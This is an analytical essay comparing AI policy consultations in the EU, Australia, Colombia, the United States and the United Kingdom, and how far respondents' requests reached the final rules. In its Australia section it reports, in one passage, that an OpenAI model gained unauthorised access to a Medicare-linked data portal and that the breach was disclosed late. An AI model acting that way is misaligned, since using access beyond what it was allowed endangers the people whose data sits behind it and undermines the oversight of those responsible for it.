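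The thesis is also inconsistent about how much text the program captured. The main text puts it at about 9% of sentences, while an appendix implies roughly half. Lake says the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which the thesis did not analyse.

A master's thesis gets less outside scrutiny than a journal article, but these problems would be just as serious in a journal. The thesis is most useful as a source of ideas about why certain requests fail. Lake does not claim to show who influenced the Act. Showing whose requests changed the law requires following individual provisions from draft to draft.

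### Facial recognition and other bans

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. A draft of the white paper that leaked in January 2020 raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years. The published version called for a public debate instead. The Commission's position had therefore shifted before the consultation opened.

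In the consultation, 28% of respondents wanted a general ban on the technology in public spaces, and 29.2% wanted EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used it there. Another 15% would have allowed it in certain cases under conditions, and 6.2% saw no need for further rules. In the European Commission's breakdown by group, 55.4% of citizens and 29.5% of civil society supported a ban. Businesses were more permissive or undecided, and their most common answer, at 30.2%, was that they had no opinion.

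About 225 of the roughly 340 respondents who wanted a ban, the strictest option, were citizens, assuming everyone answered the question. Tallberg and colleagues had good reasons to leave citizens out of a study of organisations, but doing so also removed most of the support for a ban.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal would have banned the police from using AI to identify people in public spaces in real time, except to search for victims of crime and missing children, prevent an imminent attack, or find people suspected of serious crimes. According to the impact assessment, the Commission considered the total ban that some civil society groups wanted, but rejected it because it would prevent justified uses such as responding to an imminent terrorist threat. It also decided against leaving the practice without special restrictions. Respondents to a US request for information cannot expect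 this much explanation, but the assessment does not show whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

After the consultation closed, more than 60 NGOs sent the Commission an open letter asking for several other bans. The table compares their main requests, and two others from civil society groups, with the proposal and the final law.

| Request | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
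| Ban biometric identification in public spaces | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Same approach, with stronger safeguards |
| Ban social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for companies too |
| Ban predictive policing | High-risk duties only | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality |
| Ban AI in deciding social benefits | High-risk duties only | High-risk duties only |
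| Ban AI in migration and border control | High-risk duties only | High-risk duties only |
| Require an assessment of effects on fundamental rights | No such duty | Duty for public bodies and some companies |

Civil society groups made progress on at least three of these six requests after the Commission published its proposal. The clearest case is the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The Commission considered and rejected the idea in 2021 because data protection law already required a similar exercise. Parliament added the requirement to its version of the law in June 2023, and a narrower duty survived negotiations with the Council. This counts as uptake, though the consultation only put the request on record. Groups had to persuade members of Parliament before it entered the text, and Parliament's negotiators may have wanted it anyway.

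The ban on social scoring is harder to attribute because the NGOs, Parliament and the Commission's own expert group all asked for it. Klüver had the same difficulty when studying coalitions.

Biometric identification shows how limited Parliament's power was. In June 2023 it voted for a complete ban on live identification in public spaces. The member states' governments, which are responsible for the police, insisted on exceptions, and the final text kept all three of the proposal's exceptions in some form. The proposal had already required prior authorisation by a court or an independent authority, and the final text added further conditions, such as a fundamental rights assessment before the police use a system. A total ban would have been at least as easy to write into law as a partial one, so Lake's filtering hypothesis does not explain why it failed. The law could not pass without the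 governments' votes, so they did not need to win the argument in a consultation.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The definition of "high-risk" determines which companies face most of the Act's costs. The white paper proposed applying new requirements mainly to systems that posed a significant risk because of both their sector, such as healthcare, and their use. In the consultation, 42.5% of respondents agreed with limiting the requirements to high-risk systems and 30.6% had doubts. Small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, as did a clear majority of large companies. More civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

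The 2021 proposal kept the limit, as business wanted, but changed the test. It replaced the reference to broad sectors with two categories, because the Commission argued that risky and safe sectors alike can contain both harmless and dangerous applications. The first category was AI used as a safety component in products that already need an outside inspection, such as some machinery and medical devices. The second was a list of specific uses, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and several kinds of police work.

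Business did not get everything it wanted. In 2022 Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that the draft's broad definitions could cover basic software tools. He asked Parliament to commission a substitute impact assessment to check the Commission's estimate that only about 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk (Voss, 2022). Business associations also wanted narrower definitions.

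The Council and Parliament both moved in that direction. The final Act drops the proposal's list of programming techniques, which had included ordinary statistical methods, and defines AI more narrowly. It also lets a company avoid the duties for a use on the high-risk list if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. The company decides for itself whether the system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

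In 2021 the European Commission considered a broader version of this idea, in which companies would have assessed their own risk using general criteria instead of a list. It rejected this version because businesses would face legal uncertainty and higher costs. Many companies welcomed a similar self-assessment when it returned as an exemption from the list. More than 100 civil society organisations campaigned against the exemption in September 2023 but failed to remove it. Because the text moved in the direction business asked for two years after formal comments had closed, lobbying of Parliament and governments is a more plausible explanation than the consultation. Some legislators, such as Voss, also had their own reasons for wanting a lighter law.

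Business also gained on compliance checks, without any visible change to the text. The white paper had asked who should check that high-risk systems complied. Every group's first choice was a combination of checks before a system reached the market and supervision afterwards, which had 62% support overall. Assessment by an outside body had 28% and self-assessment 21%. These figures add up to more than 100%, apparently because respondents could choose more than one answer. Among businesses, however, self-assessment was the second choice.

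The proposal combined checks before and after sale, as most respondents wanted, but it let companies do the pre-sale check themselves for most uses on the high-risk list. The Commission argued that the industry was young and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. The final Act kept this arrangement, so comparing it with the proposal shows no uptake of business views on this point. These documents don't show whether business persuaded the Commission before 2021 or the Commission reached the same view on its own.

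### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The 2020 questionnaire had no questions about general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The April 2021 proposal contained no duties for them. It regulated systems according to their intended purpose, so a model without a particular purpose did not fit any of its categories. The white paper consultation therefore cannot explain the Act's current rules for these models.

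The provisions on general-purpose systems may have begun with feedback on the proposal, in which the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, asked that the law take account of systems with many purposes. In November 2021 the Council's presidency, which the member states hold in turn, added the first text on these systems, but this said that supplying one would not by itself bring a company under the Act. In May 2022 a new presidency proposed duties for general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and the Council's agreed position of December 2022 kept a version of that idea.

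General-purpose models were on the agenda before ChatGPT, which is the usual explanation for the rules on them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six months after the first proposal for duties on such models. The release probably explains why they became one of the main disputes of 2023.

Developers were also lobbying before then. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023, in an article that Tallberg and colleagues cite, that OpenAI had asked EU officials in 2022 for lighter treatment. The company argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, even if customers could use it for high-risk purposes. The Act follows that reasoning, since it regulates general-purpose models under separate rules instead of treating them all as high-risk. But those rules brought new duties, and many legislators had come to think that the old categories did not suit these models, so it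 is uncertain how much OpenAI influenced the outcome.

In June 2023 Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others can adapt. Developers would have had to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. About 150 business executives responded with an open letter calling for laxer rules. They warned that Europe would otherwise miss its chance to rejoin the technological front rank. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both prominent developers, opposed strict rules for models.

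Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023 by creating two levels of duty. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, though many open-source developers are exempt. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

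Each side won something. Safety organisations got the binding duties they had wanted for the most capable models, and publishers and other rights holders got the copyright provisions. Developers of smaller models avoided the wider risk assessments in Parliament's version. The three governments secured a large role for a code of practice, which the Commission's AI Office had not yet organised when the Act became law.

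All these changes count as uptake in a comparison of the final Act with the 2021 proposal, but the groups behind them had very different access. The Future of Life Institute's request is in the public feedback. The copyright provisions and the two levels of duty were worked out in Parliament and in closed negotiations, where no rule required officials to publish who had asked for what.

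## Australia, Colombia and the United States, 2023 and 2024

Researchers can compare the EU's April 2021 proposal with the final AI Act, but most governments that consulted on AI in 2023 and 2024 had no law to propose yet. Australia asked in general terms how it should govern AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, published lists of questions. Colombia published a draft policy roadmap. Because Australia and the United States published no drafts, it is hard to measure how much of the respondents' advice ended up in policy there.

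In October 2025, Aaronson and Moreno compared one consultation from each country. They looked at how each government approached the public, what background material it provided, who replied and what officials did with the replies. To grade the results, they took the five-step scale of public participation and added two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve". They placed all three governments at "acknowledge" rather than "responsive" because they judged that none had changed its policies in light of the comments. Their evidence supports this judgment much better for Colombia than for the other two countries.

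### Who replied

Some percentages in the paper's text contradict its tables, so the figures below come from the tables. Australia received 510 submissions but published 447, because the others were confidential.

| Respondents | Australia: AI in general, 2023 | United States: open model weights, 2024 | Colombia: AI roadmap, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies | 106 | 30 | 18 |
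| Trade associations | 30 | 9 | no separate count |
| Universities and think tanks | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profit groups | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Public bodies | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| Business share of all replies | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Business share without individuals | 48% | 46% | 25% |

Business made up a far larger share of all respondents in Australia than in the United States. Among organisations alone, its share was almost the same in both countries, at nearly half, and close to the 44% in the EU's white paper consultation. The two countries therefore differed mainly in how many individuals responded.

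The Australian figure depends on how one classifies people who could be writing for themselves or for an employer. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) reported that about 20% of submissions came from people writing in a personal capacity, whereas Aaronson and Moreno put the share at 36%. The confidential submissions cannot explain this gap, because the 161 individuals Aaronson and Moreno counted would be 32% of all 510 submissions even if every confidential one came from an organisation. If the government's 20% is right for the published submissions, about 89 came from individuals and 358 from organisations. The business share among organisations could then be as low as 38%.

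Colombia is the exception. Academics sent more than half the replies there, though the form's question about people's field of work may have inflated their share. The "private sector" category apparently also includes trade unions, so its 25% may overstate the business share.

Less than 1% of each country's population replied, which Aaronson and Moreno criticise, but the same is true of practically every consultation. One per cent of Australians would be about 270,000 people, and even the million or so comments on US media ownership in 2003 came from less than 1% of Americans. A small number of replies is only a problem if officials miss views or information they needed, and they could still miss these with more replies.

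The paper has better evidence that the governments did little to reach people beyond the usual participants. NTIA announced its consultation on model weights in speeches at Washington policy organisations and in the Federal Register. Its notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. In an earlier paper on the same consultation, *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson found that most respondents answered only a few of the questions.

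Aaronson and Moreno call the respondents insiders, which seems the wrong word for many of the 241 individuals. Of the 241, 81 were anonymous, though some mentioned a profession such as artist or systems engineer. The individuals probably already cared about open models, so they were unrepresentative of the public but not necessarily insiders. Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising consultations through celebrities and other trusted figures, and holding regular online town halls. This would help people find out about consultations, but by Olson's reasoning it would do little about the effort of answering 52 sub-questions.

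### Colombia's nine-day consultation

Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap on 27 January 2024, opened an online form for comments on 29 January and closed it on 6 February. The call for comments did not include the draft, and one respondent mentioned having trouble finding it. The ministry's post on X came on 1 February, five days before the form closed.

The ministry published the final roadmap on 12 February, six days after the deadline. According to the document, citizens' opinions, technical suggestions and proposals had improved it. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. When Moreno asked the ministry about this in 2025, officials replied that a technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones, but the reply, as quoted in the paper, does not name any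 changes.

Staff could easily have read 73 forms in six days, and they may have made some small improvements. But they had almost no time to reconsider anything important, consult other ministries and rewrite the text. The ministry had talked to academics, industry leaders and others before it published the draft, so it had probably settled the main questions by then. This consultation would do badly if judged by the Gunning principles that British courts apply.

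The ministry may still have adopted some suggestions. Researchers could check by comparing the draft with the final roadmap line by line and matching the changes to the 73 replies. Of the three cases, only Colombia's allows uptake to be measured this way, and with so few replies it would not take long.

### Open model weights in the United States

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of publishing weights. NTIA invited comments from February to 27 March 2024 and reported in July.

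Aaronson and Moreno do not count the replies for and against openness, but they note that the anonymous respondents strongly favoured it. Several prominent organisations also favoured it. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, both argued against restrictions. Some safety organisations wanted the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous future models, because safeguards that a user can remove offer little protection against someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

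NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights at that time nor ruled out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Supporters of openness therefore got what they wanted on the immediate question. Safety organisations got a recommendation for monitoring and kept the possibility of restrictions, which was less than some had asked for.

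This outcome is evidence against calling the agency "unresponsive", if that means it disregarded what people wanted, but it does not show that the comments had any influence. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, had been an executive at Mozilla and may have favoured openness from the start. NTIA published no draft of its conclusions, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the comments changed them.

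Aaronson and Moreno's criticism that NTIA did not explain itself is stronger. By their account, the report mentions the consultation but does not show how the comments influenced its conclusions. NTIA had no legal duty to do this, because it was not proposing a rule, but a short account of the main arguments and its answers to them would have been useful. Aaronson and Moreno also criticise Davidson for saying in a speech that NTIA had "listened to concerns" without explaining what they were. This example is weak because he gave the speech on 21 March, six days before the deadline, when he could not have known what many respondents would say.

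### Audits and AI accountability

NTIA's record looks better in an earlier consultation, which Aaronson and Moreno did not include. From April to June 2023, the agency asked how audits, assessments and certification could show whether AI systems are trustworthy. It received more than 1,440 comments, over four times as many as it later received on open weights. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations. By NTIA's count, industry and its trade associations made up 48% of the organisations, non-profit advocacy groups 37%, and academic and research bodies 15%.

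Business sent about 6% of all comments but again nearly half of those from organisations. Its share of organisations' comments stayed between 46% and 48% across the three consultations by NTIA and Australia, although these covered different subjects and drew very different numbers of individuals. With only three cases, this could be a coincidence.

NTIA published its report in March 2024, with eight recommendations. In the first three, which concerned guidance, NTIA wanted the government to help develop standards for AI audits, standard disclosures about AI systems (similar to nutrition labels on food) and advice on how existing liability law applies to AI. The next two were for more investment, one in staff and testing tools and the other in research. The last three, which would have required more of companies and agencies, were for the government to require independent evaluations of high-risk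 AI systems, build its capacity to handle risks that cut across industries, and make its own suppliers follow sound practices.

Industry and civil society could both support most of the guidance and the investment, but they disagreed more about compulsory evaluations. Many companies and trade associations had asked NTIA to rely on voluntary standards and each industry's regulators, while civil society groups more often wanted binding duties. NTIA came closer to civil society here, even though industry had sent more submissions. The report also describes the commenters' disagreements and cites individual comments throughout, so Aaronson and Moreno's complaint about the open-weights report does not apply to all of the agency's work.

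Civil society groups had persuaded NTIA, or at least agreed with it, but NTIA had no power to require evaluations. It could only advise the president, other agencies and Congress, so companies had less reason to fight its recommendations than to fight a bill. Congress had not made independent evaluations compulsory by January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on AI. The new administration then held its own consultation on an AI Action Plan.

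### Australia's first consultation

Australia's industry department made the greatest effort of the three. It took comments on a discussion paper from 1 June to 4 August 2023. It also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables, three of them with ministers, for 204 participants in total. The department did not publish the participants' names, so researchers cannot tell which groups had this extra access. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that used an automated system to claim debts unlawfully from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made more people want to comment.

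Almost all submissions called for the government to address the harms of AI. According to the Australian Government, they also broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act.

Individual companies and institutes did not always fit this division. The law firm HSF Kramer found general support for regulating AI according to risk in a sample of the submissions. National Australia Bank wanted new AI rules only where existing law left a gap. OpenAI encouraged voluntary commitments for now but also recommended registration and licensing for future generations of foundation models, which is one of the strictest kinds of regulation. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, doubted that a risk-based approach would deal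 with context-specific dangers. A university research centre on automated decisions warned that some companies would have an incentive to underestimate the risk of their own systems.

In its interim response of January 2024, the Australian government accepted that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI. It promised to consult on mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, meaning binding duties on testing, transparency and accountability. It said the most advanced models might also need specific duties. In the meantime, it would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and appoint a temporary expert group. iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* quoted Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, as saying that "Australians want stronger guardrails to manage higher-risk AI".

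Australia's government was responsive in the ordinary sense of the word. Aaronson and Moreno describe how, in the document, it linked public concerns to planned measures and answered points from a software company, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. They also report that it set up the expert group partly because submissions had asked for specialist oversight. Australia nonetheless received the same grade as Colombia, which shows how coarse their scale is.

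The government had so far acted only on points that nearly everyone agreed on. It had not decided whether to amend existing laws or pass an AI Act, the main dispute between industry and the consumer groups. Respondents had also asked for a permanent advisory body, which the government said it might consider later.

### Who supported mandatory guardrails

The follow-up consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, less than half as long as the first. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails and several ways to make them law. The guardrails would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to manage risks, test the systems, keep records, allow human oversight and let affected people challenge decisions. They would also have applied to general-purpose models. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a campaign page on the consultation,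 welcomed the proposals as more mature than the 2023 paper, partly because the department recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

Australia received about 300 submissions, down from 510 the year before. The EU had a larger drop when it moved from general questions to a legal text. Australia's shorter deadline probably contributed to the drop there as well.

Swan (2024), in *Time-Consuming and Costly*, reported that Husic saw overwhelming support for regulating high-risk AI but division over how to do it. Human rights organisations, media companies, many academic institutions and the union for artists and journalists supported an AI Act like the EU's. The union accused AI developers of stealing its members' work. The software company Atlassian and Australia's four biggest banks opposed such an act. The Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, argued that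 a new regulator would be costly and would concentrate expertise in one place when every regulator needed to learn about AI.

Consumer groups supported broad legislation. CHOICE wanted laws covering the whole economy, and ACCAN supported the same approach on behalf of telecommunications customers in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The think tank Per Capita went further in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), asking for an AI Commissioner to enforce a new Act.

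As in Europe, business was divided, with media companies on the opposite side from banks and software firms. Some trade associations that disliked the idea of an AI Act did not reject mandatory rules. FinTech Australia's *Mandatory Guardrails For AI In High-Risk Settings Proposals Paper Submission* called for "targeted and proportionate guardrails" that would fill gaps in existing law. *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), from the technology industry's AIIA, supported clear, risk-based regulation as long as it left room for innovation. In theory, the government could therefore have introduced at least some mandatory guardrails without opposing most of the organisations that replied.

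### How the guardrails disappeared

Australia's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped the proposal and relied on existing laws instead. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this a major reversal. According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, one of the plan's aims was to make Australia more attractive to investors. Under the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), existing regulators remain responsible for AI in their own fields, and a new AI Safety Institute tests models and advises them.

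The government had already dropped its planned permanent advisory body. Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it* reports, from documents released to the Senate, that the department spent A$188,337 over 15 months reducing 275 applicants to a shortlist of 12. Those 12 heard nothing for six months, until officials told them in August 2025 that the body would not go ahead. The government told staff to say, if anyone asked why, that AI was evolving rapidly.

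The plan avoided an AI Act and a single regulator, as the Tech Council had wanted. It also went further than some trade associations had asked, since they had accepted new guardrails to fill gaps in existing law. These associations may have been more flexible in public than in private, or may have accepted guardrails only because they expected the government to impose them anyway.

The 2024 submissions are unlikely to explain the reversal, because most favoured regulation. Information Age points to the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy. The commission had recommended pausing work on the guardrails and passing new AI laws only as a "last resort", and had estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. Tim Ayres had also replaced Husic as the minister responsible. A different minister and new economic advice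 could have changed the policy without any lobbying, though companies may well have lobbied too.

Aaronson and Moreno's paper came out two months before the plan. They could have made a stronger case against Australia if they had written it afterwards. After announcing in 2024 that it had heard the public, the government asked for views on detailed proposals, received broad support for regulation, and then abandoned the proposals.

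### Mandatory rules for frontier developers

The policy changed again within eight months. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes as a shift from the December plan. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the standards, and Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* reports that legislation would follow in early 2027. Lander & Rogers' *Australian AI regulation* notes that the government published priorities for consumer safety on 20 July.

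The department then held a three-week consultation, from 18 September to 9 October, but only on data centres and AI training. PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* lists energy, water, skills and the effects on local communities among its topics, but not duties to test advanced models or report dangerous incidents. The consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), proposes that large data centres should impose no net costs on consumers.

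Those duties came a month later, after a security breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November.

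On the same day, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for companies that develop frontier models, the most capable ones available. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that these companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety plans among the requirements.

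The table follows four requests from the consultations of 2023 and 2024 through these changes.

| Request | January 2024 response | December 2025 plan | November 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory duties for high-risk uses of AI | Promise to consult | Dropped | Not included |
| Mandatory duties for developers of the most advanced models | Under consideration | No new duties | Planned |
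| A dedicated AI regulator | Undecided | Rejected | Planned, for frontier developers |
| Reliance on existing laws | Undecided | Adopted | Continues for most uses of AI |

The November measures match part of what respondents wanted in 2023, when many submissions suggested preventive rules for frontier models and some asked for external testing before release. They do much less for someone whose job application or insurance claim is rejected by an AI system, because they cover frontier developers rather than everyone who uses AI in a high-risk setting. They also would not apply to most banks and ordinary software companies, which had opposed an AI Act.

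The breach explains the November measures better than anything the public wrote in 2023 or 2024. It cannot explain the change in July, because the government did not learn about the breach until September. The earlier consultations may still have helped, since officials had already collected proposals for independent testing and incident reporting and did not have to invent them in a hurry. But the government already had those proposals when it dropped the guardrails in 2025.

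## The United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

Australia's government promised mandatory rules for AI, dropped them, and revived some of them after a security breach. In Britain, two successive governments promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, but neither had passed any by September 2026. The government did give up its preferred policy on whether companies may train models on copyright works without permission, after more than 11,500 people and organisations replied to a consultation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) worked on both consultations, so differences between countries or ministries alone don't explain the contrast.

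### Who answered the 2023 white paper

The Conservative government's white paper of 29 March 2023 proposed no AI law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. A central team would look for risks that no regulator covered. DSIT asked 33 questions about this plan and accepted replies for twelve weeks.

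The UK government's response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), reports 409 written submissions, of which 359 remained after officials removed duplicates, blanks and spam. Its web edition gives the numbers by type of respondent. Companies, trade associations and trade unions sent 132, and small and medium-sized firms sent another 37. Individuals sent 63, universities and think tanks 39, charities and campaign groups 28, regulators 23, and legal and professional advisers 13. The other 24 fitted none of these categories.

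Together, the two business categories made up 47% of all submissions and 57% of those not from individuals. The second figure is higher than the 44% to 48% in the EU, US and Australian consultations, but the unions inflate it by an unknown amount.

Officials also met 364 people, most of them at 19 roundtables. Seven roundtables were for industry, six for regulators, three for researchers, and three for civil society and small businesses. Charities and campaign groups sent only 8% of the submissions, so they were probably slightly better represented at the roundtables than in the written consultation.

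### What the replies changed

The table compares the main answers with the government's decisions of February 2024.

| Subject | Respondents' view | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Five principles for regulators | Over half thought they would cover the risks if implemented well | Kept |
| Existing ways to get redress for harm | Over half found them inadequate | More analysis |
| Legal duty on regulators to consider the principles | Over half in favour | Postponed |
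| Central monitoring and coordination | Nearly all in favour | Kept |
| Shared pool of AI experts for regulators | Majority in favour | Replaced by a £10 million fund |
| Balance between innovation and risk | Half thought it was right | Kept |
| Using existing law to decide who is responsible for AI | Few thought this would work fairly | More analysis, starting with the most capable models |

Most of the matches in this table are with plans the government already had. The clearest change went against the majority of respondents, who liked the idea of a shared pool of experts. Regulators said they needed tools and skills suited to their own fields, and the government gave them a fund instead. Regulators had sent only 23 of the 359 submissions, but they would have had to use the pool, which seems a good reason to give their views more weight.

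The government reported these answers for all respondents together, so readers can't tell whether companies and charities disagreed. Its wording is also imprecise in places. According to the main text, a majority disagreed that existing law on legal responsibility would work fairly, but according to an annex, most respondents either disagreed or took no side. The annex's version is much weaker evidence of discontent.

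### The case for binding requirements

The largest addition in the response was a case for future legal duties on the developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI". In the white paper, the UK government had only promised to keep the question under review. It now argued that its approach had a gap. Regulators control the uses of AI in particular fields, but a flaw in a model used in many fields could cause harm across the economy. No regulator is clearly responsible for such a model, and many would struggle to enforce existing rules against its developer.

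In one hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that another company built on a foreign developer's model. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant because the model learned from biased employment records. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be liable, even though it had no part in building or training the model.

Voluntary commitments could fill some of this gap, and seven leading companies had published safety policies at the government's request. But the government doubted that this would last. Companies were competing to release more capable models, their commercial interests might diverge from the public's, and voluntary arrangements would become harder to manage as more firms entered the market. The government therefore expected every country to want mandatory rules eventually. It suggested applying them only to models above certain thresholds,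 based on training compute and tests of dangerous capabilities.

The government did not commit to a date for legislation. Ministers would consider legislating only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, they doubted that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures, existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and they were confident that new rules would work without unduly harming innovation or competition. A government could accept the whole argument for binding rules and still never find all four conditions met at once.

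It is hard to establish who had asked for the rules. The government referred to "repeated calls" for measures aimed at foundation models. But in its summary of the answers about how to govern those models, it said that only "a small number" of respondents, which it defines as fewer than ten, wanted statutory requirements. More respondents wanted compulsory audits, and about a quarter of those who suggested improvements to the rules on legal responsibility wanted new legislation or powers. Some of them may have had model developers in mind.

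The government named 207 online respondents, including Microsoft, Stability AI and Hugging Face, but did not say who held which opinion or list the people who had replied by email. Civil society groups did not all support the idea either. Connected by Data (2023), which campaigns for the public to have more say over data, warned that too much attention to "remote and extreme risks" could lead to the neglect of near-term harms.

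Events after the consultation probably influenced the change at least as much as a handful of consultation replies did. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the government published research on the dangers of advanced AI, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit and set up an institute to test models. The United States also began to require reports on the most powerful systems. The government's response to the consultation discusses all of these events.

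### No law by September 2026

The Conservative government promised an update on the binding requirements by the end of 2024, but lost the general election that July. The new Labour government had made a firmer commitment in its manifesto, which promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in softer terms, but no bill followed. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying one partly to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed such rules.

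In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that no single body coordinates the many laws and regulators that cover some harms from AI. Nearly all respondents had wanted central coordination in 2023, and the government said in 2024 that it had begun to provide it.

The committee also found that the law does not target the companies that create AI systems, and that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use them. The government had given a similar example, about an accountancy firm, two and a half years earlier. The committee called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. These proposals go well beyond the rules for a few developers that ministers had promised, and the committee was mainly concerned with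 people's rights to equality, privacy and redress rather than catastrophic risks.

### Four options for copyright

In Britain, copying a protected work to train a model generally requires a licence unless a legal exception applies. The exception for data mining, the analysis of large amounts of data, covers only non-commercial research. In 2022 the Conservative government announced plans for a much wider exception for commercial uses, after a consultation that drew fewer than 100 replies. The creative industries objected, and the government dropped the plan in early 2023.

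The Labour government consulted on four options from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It preferred option 3, a compromise that would let developers copy any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out in a form that software could read. The change would come with measures to make developers more open about their training data.

The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the first results, based on online replies. The government's final *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences of people who replied by email.

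| Option | Share of 10,110 online replies | Share of all 11,520 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law alone | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Allow data mining with no opt-out | 0.5% | Very low |
| 3. Allow data mining with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |

Judging by the two sets of figures, people who emailed answered differently from people who responded online. About 9,330 respondents chose option 1, and about 8,900 of them responded online, which leaves about 430 of the 1,410 emails. A similar calculation gives about 440 emails for option 0. Rounding could move either number by about 100. Emailed replies were therefore roughly as likely to prefer the existing law as stronger copyright, and many stated no preference. The difference is smaller than it looks, because many supporters of option 1 also wanted copyright law to stay the same. They mainly wanted help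 enforcing it, especially a duty on developers to disclose what they had used.

### The campaign and the respondents

Creative organisations had encouraged people to respond to the consultation. Over 3,000 replies, just under a third by the UK government's count, used template letters or answers. Musicians released a silent album in protest, and newspapers across the country carried the same campaign message on their front pages on the day the consultation closed. *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, links the published figures to the creative industries' success.

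The template replies do not explain the result. Even if they made up a third of the 11,520 replies and all supported option 1, that option would still have had about 71% of the remaining replies, and the government's option less than 5%. Those remaining respondents did not represent the public, though, because people whose work AI companies might copy had much more reason to reply than anyone else.

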